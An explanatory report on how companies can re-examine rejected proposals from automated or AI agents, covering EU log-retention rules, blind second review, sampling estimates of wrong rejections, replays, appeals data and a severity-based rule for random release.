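Companies that use high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is plenty for headphones that a warehouse tests within weeks, but it is too short for a loan that may default after a year, because the company could delete the application before it learns the outcome.

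The shop can't keep every record forever either, because EU data protection law lets a company keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, and people can sometimes demand deletion. These deletions can bias the log again. The shop's reviewers rejected 140 claims as unjustified, but about 60 of them were justified. If 15 of those 60 customers ask the shop to delete their data, but only 4 of the other 80 do, 45 of the remaining 121 claims are justified, and the share of wrong rejections appears to fall from 43% to 37%.

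A company can reduce this conflict by deleting data in stages. It needs the customer's message and photo only while a second review is possible. After that, it can keep just the judgement, the reason, the chances and the outcome, and eventually only monthly totals that identify nobody. It could also keep the full text of a random 20% of old rejections and count each of them five times. This removes most of the personal data but makes the estimates noisier, and the company still needs a legal basis for keeping the rest.

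Sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, is harder to handle because a company may need it to find out whether wrong rejections fall mainly on one group. The Digital Omnibus allows companies to process such data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, isn't enough. It mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs. The company can't share the data with others, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

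The log also contains personal data about the reviewers. Comparing strict and lenient reviewers requires only a consistent code for each person, so the company can store the names separately. Viewing times need more care because, if managers use them to rate staff, reviewers may leave claims open without reading them. The times would then no longer show who is paying attention.

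## How rejected items can be examined again

A shop that keeps its rejected refund proposals can check them later. The table lists five ways to do this, starting with the least risky. All the evidence comes from other fields, so it applies to AI oversight by analogy.

| Option | What it recovers | What it can't recover | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the item instead of deleting it | Nothing yet, but later checks stay possible | A new judgement or an outcome | Storage, and the privacy risk of keeping personal data | Inference |
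| Blind second review | A second judgement | The outcome, and mistakes that reviewers share | Reviewers' time | Tested on fingerprints and mammograms |
| Replay in a test copy of the software | The action's technical effects | People's reactions, and facts outside the software | Building and updating the copy | Inference |
| Appeal by the affected person | A second judgement, sometimes with new facts | Anything about people who don't appeal | Time for staff and customers | Large records from insurance and moderation, but no random samples |
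| Random release | The outcome | Outcomes that nobody notices | Harm from bad releases | Tested in lending, payments and recommendations |

The hold comes first because the other options don't work without the item. How long a held item stays useful depends on what it proposes. A refund still makes sense a month later, but a request to restart a crashed server doesn't.

### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first answer

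Fingerprint examiners provide some of the best evidence on how many wrong rejections a second review would catch. Examiners comparing two prints can declare a match, exclude one or call the comparison inconclusive. A wrong exclusion dismisses a true match, much as a wrong rejection dismisses a good proposal. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) tested 72 examiners on prints whose origins the researchers knew. Seven months later, they gave the examiners 226 of their own wrong exclusions again, without telling them these were repeats. The examiners repeated 30% of the mistakes. From other examiners' decisions on the same prints, the researchers estimate that a different examiner would have repeated only 19%, so a blind second review by someone else would catch 81%.

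When examiners rechecked their own work, they changed 158 of their 226 wrong exclusions, but only 47 of those became matches. Another 97 became inconclusive, and in the other 14 the examiner now thought the print too poor to use. "Catch" therefore overstates what rechecking did. A reviewer who can only approve or reject has no inconclusive option, so a company shouldn't count on 81%.

Second reviewers are more likely to agree with a decision they can see. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, cite what they describe as the only empirical study of second checks in firearm examination. The odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. Knowing the conclusion had a larger effect when the first examiner had higher status. The study used real cases whose true answers were unknown,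 so it shows that hiding the first conclusion makes reviewers more independent, but not that it makes them more accurate.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) found a smaller effect in records of 1.1 million women in England. Two readers examine each mammogram, and either can recommend recalling the woman for more tests. Second readers disagreed with 38.6% of the first reader's recalls when they were blind to the first reader's decision and with 33.0% when they could see it. When the first reader saw no problem, blinding made almost no difference. A recall flags a possible problem, so it is more like a rejection than an approval. This suggests that blinding matters most for the decisions a company would want to recheck. But the study was observational, and the screening centres probably differed in other ways, because first readers also recalled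 fewer women when the second reader was blind, which blinding is unlikely to have caused.

If only rejected items get a second review, reviewers will guess the first decision even when it is hidden. The company can avoid this by mixing held rejections with approved items in the ordinary queue. This takes more time, but it also measures how often a second reviewer would reject an item that the first approved.

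### What 200 second reviews can tell a company

Suppose reviewers have rejected 10,000 proposals. The company draws 200 of them at random for a second review, and the second reviewers overturn 10. The estimated overturn rate is 10/200, or 5%. Its standard error is

√(0.05 × 0.95/200) = 1.5 points

so the 95% interval is roughly 2% to 8%, or 200 to 800 of the 10,000 rejections. (A more exact method for small counts gives 2.4% to 9.0%.) If second reviewers are always right, that is also the number of wrong rejections.

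If they had overturned none of the 200 rejections, the company still couldn't conclude that every rejection was right. At a true rate of 1.5%, a sample of 200 would contain no wrong rejections about 5% of the time, because 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The upper limit is therefore about 1.5%, or 150 rejections. Dividing 3 by the sample size is a quick way to get this limit. The elusion tests that lawyers run on unread documents use similar arithmetic.

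The precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of rejections. A sample of 200 from a million rejections would give almost the same percentages. The company would need about 800 second reviews to halve the width of the interval.

It can do better by sampling more heavily where mistakes are more likely. Suppose 2,000 of the rejected proposals scored just below the approval threshold and the other 8,000 scored far below it:

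| Score | Rejections | Second reviews | Overturned | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 2,000 | 120 | 24 | 2,000/120 = 16.7 | 400 |
| Far below | 8,000 | 80 | 1 | 8,000/80 = 100 | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 25 | | 500 |

As with inverse propensity scoring, the company multiplies each result by its weight before adding them up. Without the weights, it would calculate 25/200, or 12.5%, and report 1,250 wrong rejections instead of 500. The 95% interval is now about 2.6% to 7.4%. A simple random sample would need about 310 reviews to be this precise. The company's sample of 200 also finds 25 disputed rejections instead of 10.

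The estimate for the low-scoring group depends on a single overturned proposal. It would be zero if no proposals had been overturned and 200 if two had been. But as with random release, leaving this group out would be worse.

Reviewers' own doubts can also help decide which rejected items to sample. In the fingerprint study, a second examiner agreed with 77% of the exclusions that the first had rated medium or easier, but only 50% of those rated difficult.

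Reviewing cases far from the threshold can sometimes do more good than reviewing those close to it. Lykouris and Weng point out that cases of one kind can differ widely even if their average is far from the threshold. Suppose approving a borderline kind of proposal always gains or loses $1, while approving another kind loses $50 in 80% of cases and gains $100 in the other 20%. The second kind loses $20 on average, so a system that goes by averages would reject every proposal of that kind. A reviewer who could spot the good ones would gain an average of $20 per review, compared with at most $1 for the first kind.

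### Disagreement isn't proof of error

When a second reviewer overturns a rejection, we still don't know which reviewer is right. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 mammograms, second readers recalled 612 women whom the first readers had not. Further tests found cancer in 82 of them. The other 530 recalls, or 87%, were false alarms. The second readers were still useful, because they added 82 cancers to the 616 that the first readers had found alone. But counting all 612 recalls as the first readers' mistakes would have overstated those mistakes more than sevenfold.

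A company can correct for this if it knows how accurate its second reviewers are. Let r be the share of rejections they overturn, c the share of wrong rejections they catch, and f the share of correct rejections they overturn by mistake. The share of rejections that were wrong is then

(r − f)/(c − f)

In the simple random sample, r is 5%. If c is 81%, as in the fingerprint study, and f is zero, about 6.2% of the rejections were wrong. If f is 3%, the estimate falls to 2.6%, and about six of the ten overturned rejections were correct. If f is 5%, the ten disagreements are not evidence that any rejections were wrong. The company can estimate c and f by planting proposals with known answers in the queue.

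Where releases are safe, the company can also check second reviews against outcomes. It could release the 10 overturned proposals and a random 19 of the 190 that the second reviewers also rejected. If 6 of the 10 and 1 of the 19 turn out well, the estimate is 16 wrong rejections in the sample of 200, or 8%, because each of the 19 represents ten proposals. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on one release, but unlike the overturn rate, it includes mistakes that both reviewers made.

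Second review is limited mainly by the mistakes that reviewers share. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, studied models that choose which cases people should label next. When the labels were biased against a group, collecting more of them could make the model's bias worse, and comparing the model's accuracy across groups could identify the wrong group as disadvantaged. Likewise, more second reviews can't correct a prejudice that all of a shop's reviewers share.

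### Replays and appeals

A replay carries out the rejected action in a test copy of the software. If a reviewer rejected a command to delete temporary files, the company can run it on a copy of the file system from that moment and see which files it deletes. This could settle whether the command was dangerous without putting real files at risk. The copy has to include the files and settings that the command would have affected, and it must have no connection to real email or payment systems, because the replay could otherwise send real emails or payments.

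A replay could show that the $180 headphones refund would have gone to the right customer, but not whether the headphones were faulty. A company could also have a language model play a customer who receives a rejected draft reply. But this replaces the missing outcome with the model's guess, and if a similar model wrote the reply, the guess could contain the same mistake.

Appeals let people supply information the reviewer didn't have. For example, a customer who was refused a refund can send a photo of the fault. If the shop then pays, the refund was justified, though the first reviewer may have made a reasonable decision on the evidence available.

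Appeals provide limited data because few people make them. Many American health insurers require approval before a treatment, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers private plans within Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denials, and the insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of those. If all the denials that nobody appealed were correct, about 9% of all denials were wrong. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 81% were. The true rate is probably in between, because people with a strong case have more reason to appeal, but some of them are too ill or too busy.

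The reversal rate also varies between insurance programmes. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, which uses newer data, puts it at 67% for Medicare Advantage, 47% for Medicaid plans (which cover people on low incomes) and 43% for plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. These rates can't show which programme makes the most mistakes, because they depend on who appeals as well as how good the decisions are.

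In content moderation, appealed decisions can differ greatly from a broader sample. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' internal procedures. When Meta had people relabel samples of its enforcement actions, they judged 8% to 9% to be wrong. The figures cover different platforms and decisions, but users' choice of which decisions to appeal would produce a gap in this direction.

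An outside body can review appeals too, and it is less likely to share the company's habits. Courthouse News reports that Appeals Centre Europe, which hears disputes about moderation, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026. Appeals work only if the affected person knows about the decision. A customer will notice a refused refund but won't know that a reviewer deleted a better draft of the reply they received.

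### A rule based on severity

Releasing a random sample of rejected items is the most informative option and the most dangerous. If 95% of rejected refund claims are unjustified and the average refund is $50, releasing 200 claims costs the shop about $9,500 in unjustified refunds. Reviewing the same 200 claims a second time would take ten hours at three minutes each.

Medicine has a precedent for deciding when such an experiment is acceptable. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) consider models that predict which patients will fall ill. If doctors act on a high risk score and prevent the illness, a model trained on the results will learn that such patients are at low risk. One solution is to withhold the scores of a random group of patients from their doctors and retrain the model on that group.

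Chislett and colleagues think withholding risk scores from some patients could be acceptable for SPARRA, a Scottish model that predicts emergency hospital admission within a year, because any harm would probably be small and slow to develop, and family doctors have plenty of other information. They reject it for the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates every 15 minutes and warns of a condition that can quickly become fatal. Asking for consent wouldn't solve the problem, because volunteers are unlikely to be typical and a patient who may have sepsis is in no state to agree. They also acknowledge that inaccurate scores are dangerous in the same settings where withholding scores is most dangerous, so good data are hardest to collect where they are most valuable.

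Under a similar rule for AI oversight, the company would release rejected items at random only if the possible harm is small and repairable. It would use second review or replay for other items. If neither is possible, it would accept a range instead of a single estimate.

| Rejected item | Worst plausible result | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A $35 refund | The shop loses $35 | Random release |
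| A draft reply in an unusual tone | An annoyed customer, to whom staff can apologise | Random release |
| A command to delete old files | Permanent loss of data | Replay |
| An email with a customer's records attached | Private data reach the wrong person | Second review |
| An urgent server change, with no record of the server's state | A long outage | Neither works, so accept a range |

To apply the last row, suppose second reviews suggest that 45 of 900 rejections were wrong, and nobody can check another 100. The total number of wrong rejections is then between 45 and 145, before allowing for sampling error.

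The company should sort items by their worst plausible result, not their average. If one release in 10,000 causes a $20,000 loss and the rest do no harm, the average loss is only $2, but random release would still be a bad idea. The sorting also has to happen before the lottery. A reviewer who thinks an item is too dangerous to release can mark it ineligible, and the estimate then covers only eligible items. This rule is inferred from medicine, lending and payments, and nobody appears to have tested it on AI agents' proposals.

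### Objections and replies

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) draw on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness sometimes requires a lottery, despite the objection that a lottery treats people with identical claims differently. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a donated kidney and another has 49%, always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting it, despite an almost equal claim. They suggest giving places to the strongest candidates and holding a lottery among those near the cut-off.

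One simulation used data on unemployed people in Switzerland and a programme with places for a quarter of them. The programme was meant to help people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. When a model filled every place, about 63.3% of the places went to such people. When half of the places went by lottery to people near the cut-off, that share fell by only about 0.8 percentage points.

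This argument suits loans and job interviews better than refunds. Jain and colleagues themselves reject lotteries in criminal justice, because each defendant is entitled to a decision on the facts of the case. A customer with faulty headphones is similarly owed a refund, whatever other customers receive. A better argument for the shop's lottery is that it only adds payments, so nobody loses a refund that a reviewer approved.

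That reply doesn't work if a release can hurt the person who receives it. Chien and colleagues note that applicants may accept a loan because they take the offer as a sign that the lender expects them to repay, and then damage their credit record when they can't. Giving more weight to the lowest scores puts more of this burden on the people most likely to default. Releases can also harm outsiders, such as the merchants who lose money when a payment company lets fraud through. The severity rule excludes the worst of these cases, and the company should pay for any losses in the rest. Wrong rejections also hurt people, but those people are harder to see.

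Reviewers may resent a lottery that overrules them, or take less care if they think their decisions don't count. There is little direct evidence on this, but the company can try to prevent it by explaining the lottery in advance, keeping the original judgement in the log and not using overturned decisions to rate individuals. Ulery and colleagues never told examiners their individual results. Reviewers could also recheck their own old rejections without being told which items those are. In the fingerprint study, examiners who rechecked their own work caught 70% of their wrong exclusions, while a different examiner would have caught an estimated 81%.

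Review time is also scarce. Lykouris and Weng cite 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month for each reviewer. But ten hours of second reviews is little time for a company with 10,000 rejections to assess. Lykouris and Weng warn that setting aside a fixed amount of staff time for labelling can waste it, because the workload varies. The company can do second reviews in quiet periods, as long as it first picks the items at random from all its rejections. If it picked only from rejections made on quiet days, it would miss those made in a rush, which may contain more mistakes.

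Chien and colleagues argue that recourse, which lets applicants provide the missing evidence and apply again, is better than randomization because it gives people some control and applies the same rules to everyone. In their simulation where every feature affected repayment, applicants had to reapply 1.21 times on average with recourse and 3.59 times with uniformly random approval.

Recourse is therefore a good first choice when the requested evidence is relevant, but it can't fully replace random release, because some customers can't provide the evidence and others give up. Only randomization eventually reaches every kind of case. A shop could offer recourse to everyone and include in its lottery a few of the claims that nobody resubmits.

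Finally, some rejections should be permanent. If an agent proposes to send one customer's medical records to another, the reviewer's reason for refusing doesn't depend on the outcome, so there is no need to find out what would have happened. Keeping the item can also be wrong, as with illegal images or data that a customer has the right to delete. Checking can also cost more than it could save. If a shop rejects 20 proposals of some kind a year, and each would be worth at most $5, checking them would save at most $100 a year. In all these cases, the company can still log the number of rejections and the reasons for them, so it notices if a rare kind of rejection becomes common.
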